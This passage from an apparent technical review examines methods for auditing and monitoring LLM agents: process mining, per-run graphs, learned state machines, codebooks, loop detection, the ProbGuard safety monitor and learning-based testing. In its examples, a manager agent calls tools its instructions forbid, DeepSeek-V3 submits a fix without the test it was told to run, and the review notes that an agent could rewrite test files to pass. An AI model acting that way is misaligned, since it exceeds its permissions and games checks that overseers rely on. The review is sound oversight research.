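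Other studies measured which explanations people preferred. Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of explanations for an agent crossing a small grid. Participants preferred explanations that covered the agent's overall strategy and gave plenty of information. This is mildly encouraging for behavioural models, which describe overall strategy, but the grid was so simple that the reason for a single move was often obvious. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) compared an interactive visual display with written explanations produced by Hayes and Shah's method. All ten participants, who were computer science students, preferred the display, and some gave up on the written explanations. The display showed the conditions behind each action, taken from a decision tree rather than a state machine.

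Preferences and self-ratings are poor substitutes for a test of understanding. In the rescue study, people answered twice as many questions correctly with the chart as with the animation, but of their seven ratings, which included satisfaction and trust, only completeness differed significantly. To test directly whether a machine like those in ATLAS helps people understand an agent, researchers could give some people the diagram, others a written summary and others a few raw traces, with the same time to study them. Everyone would then predict the agent's next steps in held-out runs and say where failing runs went wrong.

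## Auditing what an agent does across many runs

Auditing here means checking many runs against what someone intended the agent to do. It differs from scoring outcomes, which counts how many runs succeeded, and from reading transcripts, which covers one run at a time. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs in which different language models repaired the same bug in Django, a web framework. Devstral edited the faulty file several times, repeated a failed edit, and then tested the result. DeepSeek-V3 edited the file once and submitted it without running a test, although the harness's prompt included an instruction to test the fix.

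Both runs succeeded, so they get the same outcome score. Someone reading the second transcript would notice the missing test, but would have to read many more runs to learn whether DeepSeek-V3 usually skips it. An audit therefore needs a description of what happened across the runs and a standard to compare it with. The standard can come from the agent's written instructions or from runs that someone has judged correct.

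### IBM's calculator study

Fournier and colleagues at IBM used written instructions as their standard. Their calculator program has three agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. One breaks an expression into steps, one calculates with arithmetic tools, and a manager assigns the work. The manager's instructions are to delegate and not to call tools itself. All 290 runs used the expression 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, which contains each basic operation once.

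The group analysed the logs with *process mining*, a set of techniques for reconstructing a business process, such as handling an insurance claim, from timestamped records. Each tool call became a table row containing the run's number, the time, and a symbol that combined the agent's name with the tool's. Using the tool's name alone, such as ADDITION, would have hidden the study's main finding.

Two algorithms turned the table into diagrams. The Heuristics Miner, a standard process-mining algorithm, looks at how often one symbol directly follows another. If $b$ directly followed $a$ in $n_{ab}$ cases and $a$ directly followed $b$ in $n_{ba}$ cases, the link from $a$ to $b$ scores

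$$\frac{n_{ab}-n_{ba}}{n_{ab}+n_{ba}+1}.$$

A consistent order scores close to 1 and a variable order close to 0. For example, if addition came directly after division 90 times and directly before it 10 times, the link from division to addition would score 80/101, or about 0.79. The other algorithm uses the timestamps to infer which calls depend on which, and marks the points where runs split.

In most runs, the manager called the arithmetic tools directly instead of delegating. The calculator also sometimes called a tool for evaluating parentheses, although the expression has none. In the logs, the language model had put parentheses around parts of it. Neither behaviour necessarily changes the answer, so checking only the final result could miss both. The manager's direct calls hardly matter in a calculator, but they would matter if the tools issued payments and the company had deliberately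 kept those tools away from the manager.

Fournier's group first changed the specification to give the manager an explicitly empty list of tools, but the manager still called some. They then rewrote the calculation task and the manager's "backstory", the text describing its role, to forbid tool use more strictly. After that, only the calculator called tools. This comparison is better evidence about causes than the dependency diagram, which is based only on timing. But the group do not say how many runs they checked after each change, so the manager may still break the rule occasionally.

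### Intended and unintended branching

Runs on the same input often differ, and a developer needs to know which differences to remove. Fournier and colleagues call a split between runs a *decision point* if the specification requires a choice there, and a *variation point* if the runs differ only because the language model behaves inconsistently. Suppose a coding agent's instructions are to submit its work if the tests pass and to edit again if they fail. The split after TEST is a decision point. If the agent searches the web before its first edit in only some runs, and its instructions don't mention this, that split is a variation point.

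To classify a split, Fournier's group write it as a rule and ask a language model to find matching text in the specification. In their one demonstration, either the calculator or the manager did the addition after the calculator had divided. The model found an instruction to multiply, divide, add and subtract in that order and labelled the rule as implied by it, so the split counted as a decision point. But the instruction covers only the order of the operations, and the runs differed in which agent did the addition. The group noticed this mismatch and left it for the developer to resolve.

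The wording of the request made this mistake likely because any statement that was equivalent to the rule, implied it or followed from it would qualify, even a sentence that matched only half of the rule. It would be safer to ask about each branch of the rule separately. Here, no instruction allows the manager to add, and the manager's own instructions forbid it. The group describe the calculator as a toy example and call for tests on real applications.

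### Graphs of coding-agent runs

Liu and colleagues examined agents that do real work. They ran two coding harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands, with four language models each on the 500 software bugs in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which gave 4,000 runs. Their method, Graphectory, draws a separate graph for each run, whereas a learned state machine pools many runs. It works in three steps:

1. A program splits compound commands into single actions and gives each distinct action, including its arguments, one node. If the agent repeats an action exactly, the path returns to the same node and forms a loop.
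2. The program adds one set of arrows for the order of the steps and another for location, leading from a directory to a file and from a file to a block of code.
3. It labels each node as localization (finding the fault), patching or validation, or as general if none of these fits. Running a test counts as localization before the first patch and as validation afterwards.

The last step uses an action's context, which rules based only on tool names cannot use. The program can then shorten each run to a string of phases. DeepSeek-V3's run on the Django bug becomes $L_6P$, meaning six localization steps and one patch. Under SWE-agent's prompt, the agent should localize, patch and validate, in that order. The automatic check lets an agent return to an earlier phase but flags any run that skips a phase or patches before localizing. It flags this run because the validation phase is missing.

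Successful runs almost always ended in validation, while failed runs often ended in localization or patching. Part of this difference may come from the harnesses' limits, because an agent that hits a limit stops in whatever phase it has reached. The limit was \$2 per bug for SWE-agent and 100 steps for OpenHands.

The order of the phases differed too. When Devstral in SWE-agent fixed an easy bug, the most common pattern was two localization steps, a patch and a validation. When it failed on a hard bug, the most common pattern was three localization steps followed by four rounds of patching and validation. For most combinations of harness and model, failed runs also had larger graphs with more repeated actions.

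Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception because it explored widely and tested its patches several times even when it succeeded, so the size of its graphs did not separate success from failure. For most combinations, graphs were also larger for bugs that take people longer to fix. A large graph with many loops may therefore reflect a hard bug or a careful agent, so an auditor should compare runs on tasks of similar difficulty.

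In *Graphectory Viewer*, Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) report that the logs averaged 35,664 lines and the graphs about 35 nodes. They gave five people 10 minutes with each of two viewers to find runs with particular features, such as a command that occurred at least 20 times. The participants got 2 of 25 answers right with SWE-agent's command-line viewer and 21 of 25 with the graphs. All five used the command-line viewer first, which gave them practice before they saw the graphs, and the tasks suited a visual display. A short script could have found most of these features, so the test is weak evidence of how well people would judge an agent's strategy from a graph.

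### Learning the required steps from passing runs

Many tasks have no written plan to check an agent's runs against. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) describes a method developed at Microsoft that derives a standard from 2 to 10 runs known to be correct. In the paper's example, an agent opens the code editor VS Code and searches for text. A loading screen appears in only some of the correct runs, so an exact comparison between runs would raise false alarms.

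The method first arranges the screenshots from the correct runs in prefix trees and merges screenshots that show the same situation. It compares the images numerically and uses a multimodal language model to decide unclear cases. It then looks for *dominators*, a concept from compiler design. State $d$ dominates state $s$ if every path from the start to $s$ passes through $d$. The states that dominate the successful end state are the ones that every correct run must visit. A new run passes if it visits all of these states in order and finishes in the right state, whatever else it does in between.

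In the coding example, Runs A and B passed, and every path to "passed" goes through SEARCH, EDIT and TEST. A run that edited the code and submitted it without testing it would fail the check. Cho and colleagues' tests with deleted steps showed that replay is weaker at detecting this kind of fault.

Sharma and colleagues learned the required states from 3 passing runs and tested them on 25 others. Of these, 11 were correct, 11 contained a product bug and 3 contained a mistake by the agent. The method correctly classified all 25 as passing or failing. It was worse at identifying why a run failed, recognising 8 of the 11 product bugs and 1 of the 3 agent mistakes.

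The baseline was the agent's own reports of success, which had a stated accuracy of 82.2%. This is hard to reconcile with the group's counts, which include only one false success and one false failure. Two errors in 25 runs would give an accuracy of 92%.

The perfect detection score comes from an easy test. The group created the product bug by using a computer without the VS Code extension under test, so the failing runs probably lacked whole screens. A subtler bug might leave every required screen in place. The sample is also small, so detecting all 14 faults is consistent with a miss rate of up to 19%, and accepting all 11 correct runs is consistent with rejecting up to 24% of correct runs.

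With so few examples, the method can also mistake an optional state for a required one. If a loading screen appears in 80% of correct runs, the chance that it appears in all three examples is $0.8^3$, or 51%. The method would then treat it as required and reject the other 20% of correct runs. With ten examples, the chance falls to 11%.

Adding more example runs does not help if some of them are bad. DeepSeek-V3 fixed the Django bug without testing its patch. If a developer included that run because the fix worked, testing would no longer be a required step. Someone therefore has to check how each example run reached its result, as well as whether it succeeded.

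### Whether the harness or the model shapes behaviour

When a developer replaces an agent's language model, an auditor needs to know how much of the last audit still applies. Much of it should still apply if Cho and colleagues are right that the harness shapes an agent's behaviour more than the model does. Their best-known evidence is a single state machine that replays all four models' tau2-bench traces with a fitness of 1.000. This evidence is weak because they built the machine from the same four models' traces.

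The machines they built separately for each model are stronger evidence, because nothing in the construction forces them to agree. These machines had almost the same states and shared 80–92% of their transitions. Still, the rules of the conversation account for some of the overlap. A tool's result has to follow each tool call, so any two models that use the same tools will share those transitions.

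The symbols could also hide differences between the models. They include a tool's name but not its arguments, so a \$20 refund and a \$2,000 refund look the same. Every message the agent writes to the customer has the same symbol, whether the agent is asking for permission, refusing a request or making a false promise. The 8–20% of transitions that the machines did not share may matter most to an auditor, who is often looking for rare and unwanted steps.

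A more basic problem is that all four models worked in the same harness on the same tasks, so comparing them cannot show whether the harness has a larger effect than the model. Liu and colleagues varied both the model and the harness. The table gives the average number of nodes per graph, where each node is a distinct action. Jyu and colleagues calculated these averages from the same runs.

| Language model | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
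|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.6 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.0 | 26.0 |
| Devstral | 23.5 | 72.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.5 | 59.9 |

Here the model matters more, accounting for about 61% of the variation among the eight averages, while the harness accounts for 23%. The other 16% comes from particular combinations of model and harness, mainly those with Devstral, whose graphs are three times larger in OpenHands. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because Devstral's developers trained it with OpenHands. These shares might change with other harnesses, since the two compared do the same job.

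The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. A harness determines which tools an agent has and, to some extent, which step can follow which. The model can still strongly influence how many different things the agent tries and how often it repeats them.

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, a much broader comparison that covers 80 models and 50 harnesses, also found differences between models. The study estimated the average effect of each task and each harness on 318 features of behaviour, subtracted those effects, and tested what was left. It kept the 79 features that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks, and different enough between models. The last criterion required the model to account for at least 10% of the remaining variation, which is a low bar. Because the study subtracted the harness effects first, its results do not show whether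 the model or the harness influences behaviour more.

They reduced the 79 features to six traits, two describing actions and four describing language, such as how talkative or absolutist a model is. A machine built from tool-name symbols could not reveal the four language traits, because those symbols discard the wording of messages. After a change of model, an auditor can probably reuse the symbols and expect most of the old arrows to reappear, but conclusions about how often the agent does something, or what it tells people, need to be checked again.

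### Step counts and codebooks

Some audits do not need a state machine. A table of how often each agent called each tool could have shown IBM's main finding, because any arithmetic call by the manager broke its instructions. The diagrams also showed where in a run those calls happened.

A table of adjacent step pairs contains the same information as a state machine with one state per symbol. Cho and colleagues compared pair counts with features from a state machine for predicting failure on SWE-agent. On held-out runs, pair counts alone gave an AUROC of 0.698, which rose to 0.793 when they added symbol frequencies and summary figures such as run length. Features from the state machine gave 0.813.

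The last gain of 0.02 is not clear evidence for the machine, because the machine's features included message lengths and error rates in each state, while the rival feature sets had no information about message content. Each state in these machines stands for one symbol, so an analyst could calculate the same figures for each symbol without building a machine.

A state machine lets an auditor ask about whole paths, such as which steps every route to success includes, or whether the agent could reach a refund without asking for confirmation. If the auditor can already name the pattern, searching the logs is simpler and more exact. A machine with one state per symbol can join the start of one run to the end of another, showing a path that no run took. Such a path is a reason to look for a real case or run a new test, not a finding in itself.

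Both counts and state machines depend on symbols that someone has chosen in advance. A *codebook*, a list of named behaviours with definitions, can come from the runs themselves. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, present AutoTraceGT, which has language models write one. It automates *grounded theory*, a method from the social sciences in which researchers build their categories from the data:

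1. One language model reads each run in pieces and attaches short labels to what happens, each with a quotation as evidence.
2. Another groups the labels from a batch of runs into categories and notes how the categories relate.
3. A third compares these with the existing codebook and merges, splits or adds categories. The process stops when successive batches add almost nothing new.
4. A fourth writes an account of why runs succeed or fail, based on the finished codebook.

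Lu and colleagues tested the codebooks on three benchmarks for which human experts had already listed types of failure. The codebooks covered 74% of the experts' types on GAIA (research questions), 75% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) and 91% on WebShop (online shopping). They also covered the experts' explanations of 58% of individual failures on GAIA, 82% on ALFWorld and 88% on WebShop. The language model GPT-5 decided what counted as a match, and the closely related GPT-5-mini had written the codebooks, so the two models may misread failures in the same way.

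Between 11% and 40% of the codebook categories matched nothing on the human lists. The group interpret these as patterns that the experts missed. This is convincing for one ALFWorld category, in which the agent sometimes produced no action when one was due, because the nearest human categories covered only invalid or impossible actions. Other unmatched categories may be mistakes, and the group advise treating all categories as hypotheses for people to review.

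Codebooks can capture differences in behaviour that symbols based on tool names, such as EDIT or CLICK, would miss. On SWE-agent, successful runs tended to write a small program that reproduced the bug before changing the code, while failed runs tended to use sweeping workarounds. On a set of web-browsing tasks, clicking a visible button was associated with success, but clicking and then finishing without checking the result was associated with failure.

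AutoTraceGT's full procedure did not always improve failure prediction. Lu and colleagues compared its codebook with a simpler one that language models wrote in a single request from a few example runs, using each to predict failure from partial runs. The simpler codebook gave a higher AUROC on tau-bench's customer-service tasks with all four language models they tried, but AutoTraceGT's did on SWE-agent. AutoTraceGT also needs many model calls for each run, so Lu and colleagues recommend it only for analysing stored logs. By contrast, Cho's group built their machines in milliseconds once they had written the rules for the symbols.

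An auditor could combine the two approaches by learning a state machine from the codebook's categories. The codebook analysis records which behaviours occur in a run and which occur together, but not their order, which the state machine would add. ATLAS already learns state machines from categories that a language model proposes. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues list auditing among its uses, but they have not tested it on an audit.

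## Failure loops and early signs that a run will fail

When an audit shows that an agent keeps repeating itself, the auditor still has to work out whether the repetition is leading to progress. Alternating between editing and testing is normal. Runs B and C both cycled between EDIT and TEST, but the agent fixed one error after another in Run B and made no progress in Run C.

### When repetition becomes a failure loop

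A definition of a failure loop needs a measure of progress as well as a repeated pattern to separate these cases. A run is in a failure loop once the agent has gone through the same sequence of symbols $k$ times in a row and the measure of progress has not improved since the first time. The auditor chooses the symbols, $k$ and the measure. If $k = 3$ and a changed error message is taken as a rough sign of progress, Run C enters a failure loop at its third test. Run B never enters one, because each of its tests gave a new result.

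The measure of progress can be misleading, because a run can repeat itself without being stuck. An agent that adds print statements to find a fault may get the same error three times while it learns where the fault is. An agent waiting for a long build to finish is right to repeat exactly the same check every minute.

*TIDE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing how agents improve during a run, relies on the state of the environment instead of a separate measure of progress. A *cycle* is a series of actions that starts and ends in the same environment state and visits no state twice in between. A single action that changes nothing is also a cycle. A *loop* is a cycle that exactly repeats the one immediately before it, and the *loop ratio* is the share of the agent's actions that belong to loops:

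$$\text{loop ratio} = \frac{\text{actions in loops}}{\text{all actions}}.$$

Suppose an agent crossing a grid walks into the same wall five times in a row during a run of ten actions. The first bump is a cycle but isn't counted as a loop, because the agent may learn something from it. The next four are loops, so the ratio of loops to actions is 40%.

Under this strict definition, Run C would have a ratio of zero if each edit left the files in a new state, even though the error never changed. The ratio is therefore better suited to games and simulated tasks than to coding, because an agent in a game or simulation can easily return to exactly the same state.

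### How often agents loop

*TIDE* reports the loop ratio for 17 language models in five simulated environments. The highest was 63.3%, for the small model Mistral-7B-Instruct in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 never exceeded 0.2%. The ratio was below 5% in 53 of the 85 combinations of model and environment, although the paper describes high ratios as common to most models. Larger models usually looped less than smaller ones from the same family. On WebShop, the ratio was 36.7% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 5.7% for one with 30 billion, but in FrozenLake the larger model looped slightly more.

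An agent that avoids loops can still fail by trying a series of new actions that don't work. GLM-4-32B had a loop ratio of 0.0% on ALFWorld's household tasks but completed only 37.9% of them.

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) uses a much broader definition of a loop. Agents had up to 30 steps to get from one Wikipedia page to another by choosing links, and a game counted as containing a loop if the agent visited any page twice. The *recovery rate* was the share of games with a loop that the agent still won. On easy games, where the shortest route took three or four steps, Gemini 3 looped in 13% of games and recovered in 62% of those. On hard games, where the shortest route took seven or eight steps, it looped in 86% and recovered in 10% of those. It won every hard game in which it did not loop. Claude Opus 4.5 looped in 92% of hard games and recovered in 12%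 of those.

A model can revisit a page several times and still win. In one game, Gemini 3 reached the page "Parthenon" at steps 9 and 15 and chose the link to "Athens" both times. When it returned at step 26, it noted in its reasoning that it was stuck, chose "Ephesus" instead and went on to win. In another game, it moved between the pages for two neighbouring Indian towns from step 8 until the game ended, with only a few detours. Both games contain a loop by this definition, so the recovery rate is needed to tell such cases apart. It can also separate models that loop equally often. Kimi K2 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model both looped in 73% of medium games, but Kimi K2 recovered in 29% of them and Llama in 17%.

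Stronger models have since replaced most of those in both studies, so the rates are a poor guide to how often current agents loop.

### Whether loops cause failure

In the Wikipedia games, the success rate was about one percentage point lower for each extra percentage point of games with a loop. Part of this relationship arises because failed games ran to the 30-step limit, which left far more time to revisit a page. Gemini 3's successful hard games took about 12 steps on average.

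*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) has the same problem. Its puzzle has four moving parts, and the agent must discover which part blocks which. The paper defines a loop as any sequence of three or more actions that occurs at least twice in a trial, even if other actions come in between. An agent that moved parts at random for 20 steps would repeat some three-step sequence in roughly three trials out of four. If it solved the puzzle after eight steps, the chance would be under one in ten. The study found a correlation of −0.69 between loops and success, but a negative correlation would appear even if loops did no harm.

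In a simulated experiment, Zenkri and Brock also gave GPT-4o false reports of what its actions had done, at random and at varying rates. Its success rate rose from 23% with accurate reports to about 66% when 40% of the reports were false, and the probability of looping fell by about 26%. The false reports may have pushed the agent out of repetitive sequences. But trials that succeed sooner also have less time to loop, so the higher success rate may partly explain the fall in looping. An experimenter could separate these effects by interrupting only the repeated sequences and keeping the reports accurate.

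Frequent returns to earlier states can accompany failure in one set of agent logs and success in another. Cho and colleagues counted how often each run returned to a state it had already visited in the learned machine. In the SWE-agent logs, which record coding runs, failed runs averaged 54.8 returns and successful runs 25.3. In the WebArena web-browsing logs, failed runs averaged 6.4 and successful runs 9.9. Successful runs also had more returns in the AgentNet and GUI-Odyssey collections. An alarm based on the number of returns and tuned to coding agents would mostly flag successful runs in WebArena.

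### Calculating the chance of success

A Markov chain supplies two numbers that help to separate useful cycles from failure loops: how often a run is likely to return to a state, and how likely it is to succeed from there. Both come from treating the run as an *absorbing chain*, in which every run eventually reaches an ending that it cannot leave. For the original coding chain, with the states in the order SEARCH, EDIT, TEST, the moves between states form the matrix $Q$, and the moves to "passed" and "gave up" form the matrix $R$:

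$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.7 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries of $Q^2$ are the probabilities of moving from one state to another in exactly two steps, those of $Q^3$ in three steps, and so on. Adding up the probabilities for every number of steps gives the expected number of visits to each state:

$$N = I + Q + Q^2 + \dots = (I-Q)^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3.33 & 3.33 \\ 0 & 3.33 & 3.33 \\ 0 & 2.33 & 3.33 \end{pmatrix}.$$

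The top row contains the earlier average of 3.3 tests per run. Multiplying $N$ by $R$ gives the chance of each ending. From any of the three states, a run has a 67% chance of passing and a 33% chance of giving up. The diagonal entry for a state equals $1/(1-r)$, where $r$ is the chance that a run in that state will return to it. For TEST, $r$ is 0.7.

A state with a high diagonal entry and a low chance of success is a likely failure loop. The cycle through TEST does not appear to be one, because two in three runs eventually leave it with a pass.

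The calculation has a serious flaw as a warning system because the chain doesn't record past failures. It gives a 67% chance of success from EDIT before the first test and the same 67% after ten failed tests in a row, when most engineers would expect the run to fail.

The error can be large. In the earlier mix of runs, half are stuck and the other half pass each test with probability 0.5. A chain with one TEST state gives every test an 8% chance of passing, which is too low for new runs and too high for runs that have already failed several tests. The true chance is 25% at the first test, but it falls to 5.6% after three failures and 0.8% after six, because most of the runs still going are stuck.

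### Giving the chain a memory

One repair is to record progress in the symbols and split the states that follow. With the symbols TEST_NEW_ERROR and TEST_SAME_ERROR, and separate EDIT states after SEARCH, after a new error and after a repeated one, Runs A, B and C give these results:

| State | Expected visits once a run reaches it | Chance of eventually passing |
|---|---|---|
| TEST (original chain) | 3.3 | 67% |
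| TEST_NEW_ERROR | 2 | 50% |
| TEST_SAME_ERROR | 4 | 0% |

The failure loop was not visible in the average. The new chain predicts that a run that repeats an error will repeat it three more times and then give up. The overall pass rate is still 67% because the chain only divides the same successes differently. The 0% success rate comes from only three edits, all in Run C, and is consistent with a true rate of up to 63% per edit. A real monitor would need data from many more runs that repeated an error.

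Wang and colleagues use a counter as another form of memory in ProbGuard, to check traffic rules with deadlines. One such rule requires a car to move off within 10 seconds of a green light if nothing with priority is in its way. A countdown of 100 steps starts when the light turns green, stops if the car moves, and leads to a "violation" state if it runs out. Each state of the combined chain pairs a driving situation with a countdown value.

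The countdown needs no extra traces, because the probabilities still come from the original chain. For the same reason, it cannot capture any difference in behaviour between a car that has waited eight seconds and one that has waited one. Suppose the coding agent had a limit of ten tests. After nine failures, a countdown would lower its estimated chance of success from 67% to 20%, because only one test is left and that test still has the usual 20% chance. The chain would need separate states for early and late tests, each with its own counts, to show that late tests succeed less often.

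### Predicting failure from the steps of a run

An analyst can also use the state machine to describe each run and train a classifier on the descriptions, instead of calculating the chance of failure from the chain. Cho and colleagues replayed each run and recorded, for every state, how often the run visited it, how long its messages were and how often they contained errors. They added five measures of surprise, based on how improbable each step was under the state machine. They then trained a standard classifier, built from 200 small decision trees, to predict failure and tested it on held-out runs.

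The AUROC was 0.94 on the telecom tasks of tau2-bench, 0.90 on WebArena and 0.89 on the safety benchmark ATBench. It was lower on SWE-agent (0.80), OSWorld (0.77) and SWE-smith (0.70). All are well above guessing, so the way a run unfolds helps predict its outcome.

It is less clear how much the state machine adds. On SWE-agent, simple statistics such as run length and symbol frequencies scored 0.72 and the full method 0.80, but the gap shrank to 0.02 in the closer comparison described earlier, which used richer sequence statistics. The highest score in the study, 0.962 in cross-validation on telecom, came from a small neural network that did not use the state machine, only symbol frequencies, run length and the variety of symbols. The main method scored 0.946. Still, adding features from the state machine raised the scores of neural networks in 20 of 21 comparisons, usually by a few hundredths.

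Cho's group also tested the chance-of-failure calculation. They rebuilt ProbGuard's method for five collections, using the ordinary symbols as states and treating those most associated with failure as unsafe. Even with the best of 20 settings for each collection, its average AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.82 for the classifier. The rebuilt version lacked the expert-written predicates ProbGuard was designed to use, and it relied on a single probability while the classifier used dozens of features. The test is therefore weak evidence of how ProbGuard performs in its own setting, but it suggests that a memoryless chain over tool names is a weak predictor of failure.

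All these scores use complete runs, which makes prediction easier. In a simpler version of the SWE-agent classifier, the strongest sign of success was that the agent reached the step where it submits its work. The last ten moves alone gave an AUROC of 0.83, but neither signal is available early enough to save any computation.

With only the first tenth of each SWE-agent run, the machine's features scored 0.66 and simple statistics scored 0.40. With the first half, the scores were 0.73 and 0.68. A score of 0.40 is worse than guessing, so the comparison at one tenth overstates the machine's advantage. In SWE-smith, the machine had no consistent advantage from a quarter of the way through onward. A run's length isn't known until it ends, so a live monitor would have to make its predictions after a fixed number of steps rather than a fixed fraction of the run.

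### Stopping runs early

Cho and colleagues simulated a monitor that stops a run when it returns to earlier states too often or visits too few different ones. On SWE-agent, the monitor acted after 32% of a run on average. Its *precision*, the share of flagged runs that really failed, was 85.9%. Its *recall*, the share of failing runs that it flagged, was 95.5%. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 0.904.$$

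That result is less impressive when compared with flagging every run. Since 84.3% of SWE-agent runs fail, flagging all of them gives a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.914. F1 does not count successful runs that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged, so false alarms barely lower it when successes are rare.

Based on the published rates, about 843 of every 1,000 runs would fail without the monitor and 157 would succeed. The monitor would stop about 805 of the failing runs and 132 of the successful ones. Stopping nearly every run would save a great deal of computation, but it would reduce the agent's success rate from about 16% to under 3%.

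AUROC is a fairer measure here because the failure rate does not affect it. A quarter of the way through a run, close to when the monitor usually acts, the machine's features ranked a failing run above a passing one 66% of the time. This is better than chance, but too weak to justify stopping most of the runs it flags.

The monitor is more useful with a stricter threshold. When it flagged only runs with an extremely high rate of returns, it picked out about 38 of the 400 test runs, all of which failed. These made up 11.3% of the failures. A random selection of 38 runs would contain only failures about once in 650 attempts. The monitor flagged runs 59% of the way through on average, so stopping them then would save only a modest amount of work, but a developer could reasonably let it restart an agent automatically.

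The thresholds don't transfer well to other agents. On the airline tasks, flagged runs were 1.27 times as likely to fail as the average run. On SWE-smith the monitor did no better than picking runs at random, and on the retail tasks it did slightly worse.

Many failures involve no loop. When Cho's group sorted the failed SWE-agent runs into two clusters, 44% were long runs stuck in repeated editing. The other 56% were short, and nearly all ended with the agent submitting a wrong solution, which can be detected only by checking the solution.

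### ProbGuard's warnings and interventions

ProbGuard uses the same kind of absorbing-chain calculation to predict unsafe behaviour instead of task failure. Before deployment, Wang and colleagues calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe from each state onward. During a run, the monitor looks up the probability for the current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold. It can halt the agent or add a warning to the prompt with the safety rule, the current state and the risky move.

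They tested both responses on a simulated household agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Halting runs at random would reduce unsafe runs and completed tasks by the same proportion. At every threshold, ProbGuard reduced unsafe runs by a larger proportion than completed tasks. At 0.7, for example, it removed 87% of the unsafe runs and 66% of the completed tasks. The chain therefore contains information about which runs are dangerous, even though it was built from only 30 traces.

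Warnings balanced safety and task completion better than halting did. They cut unsafe runs from 40.6% to 14.1%, while completed tasks fell from 59.4% to 47.7%. Both results are better than those from halting at 0.5. But the experiment didn't compare the warnings with a fixed safety reminder, added to the prompt without any prediction. Such a reminder might have achieved part of the improvement, so we can't tell how much came from the learned chain.

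The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system built from neural networks and hand-written rules, with no language model. ProbGuard gave a warning beforehand in each of seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. The earliest warning came 38.7 seconds ahead, at a threshold of 0.7. But at that threshold the monitor also flagged every safe run. The figure is therefore worth little, because an alarm that went off at the start of every run would warn even earlier.

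At 0.3, the threshold with no false alarms, the seven warning times ranged from 0.01 to 15.8 seconds, and three were under one second. Since the monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to make a prediction, the shortest warning would arrive too late to use. Useful early warning without false alarms was therefore possible in about half of these scenarios.

### Endless loops in program code

A developer can look for some loops without running the agent at all. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of agent projects for *infinite agentic loops*, in which the software can keep calling a model or tool with no effective limit. Their program, IAL-Scan, works in three stages:

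1. It builds a graph of how control passes between model calls, tools and agents. The graph includes connections that the code makes only through an agent framework, such as a tool that the framework calls on the model's behalf.
2. It finds cycles in the graph that contain a costly operation, such as a model call, or that make the stored conversation longer each time.
3. It checks whether a limit on turns, retries or time covers the whole cycle. If an inner agent may take only ten turns but an outer loop can restart it forever, the limit does not count.

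In an assistant published by NVIDIA, for example, whenever the model's reply is empty, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output." and calls the model again. If the replies stay empty, the code repeats this without limit, and the conversation grows with each call.

The search covered 6,549 projects and produced 340 candidates. A language model reduced these to 74, and human reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. All 68 lacked a strong limit. The reviewers confirmed only that the code allows an endless loop, so the result doesn't show how often running agents get stuck. These flaws appeared in 0.7% of the projects, so missing limits look fairly rare, although IAL-Scan may have overlooked some.

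Searching code and learning from traces find different problems. A harness that stops every run after 20 turns would pass Hou and colleagues' check, but the agent could still waste all 20 turns on the same failed edit. The check deliberately excludes lack of progress that is not visible in the code. This includes the loops in *TIDE* and the Wikipedia games, because both studies limited the number of steps. Learning from traces can miss a flaw like the one in NVIDIA's assistant, which would not appear in the logs until the model returned an empty reply.

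## Choosing the next tests with a learned model

Logs contain only the situations that happened to come up. A tester can create new ones on purpose, and a learned model can help to decide which are worth the cost. The work goes in a loop:

1. Learn a model from the runs so far.
2. Find something in it that is rare, uncertain or risky.
3. Design a test that should take the agent there.
4. Run the test and judge the result.
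5. Add the new trace to the logs and learn the model again.

Software engineers call this *learning-based testing*. *Beyond Pass/Fail* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025) reviews 52 papers on the subject, mostly about conventional software, and traces the idea to the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker in the early 1980s. In Budd and Angluin's theory from the same period, a set of tests is adequate, and the loop can stop, once a model inferred from the tests behaves exactly like the program. In practice, testers stop when new tests no longer change the model or the budget runs out.

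### Picking a target

To *cover transitions*, a tester tries to make every possible step happen at least once. In Runs A, B and C, the coding agent never ran the tests before its first edit, so the model has no arrow from SEARCH to TEST. A bug report that asks for the current test results first would probably make the agent go from SEARCH to TEST.

*Reducing uncertainty* means collecting data where an estimate is both uncertain and important. The success rate after a repeated error, for example, rests on only three edits. Since one run in three reached a repeated error, 20 more ordinary runs would produce only about seven useful ones. The tester could instead save the repository and conversation from Run C just after its second failed test, then restart the agent from there 20 times. If the next edit failed every time, the upper limit on the success rate would fall from 63% to 12%. However,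 these restarts would be stronger evidence about that one saved moment than about repeated errors in general.

A tester who wants to *find failures* looks for places where the agent might break a rule. If the agent's instructions forbid changing the test files, the saved moment from Run C is a good place to look, because rewriting the test is one of the few ways left to make it pass.

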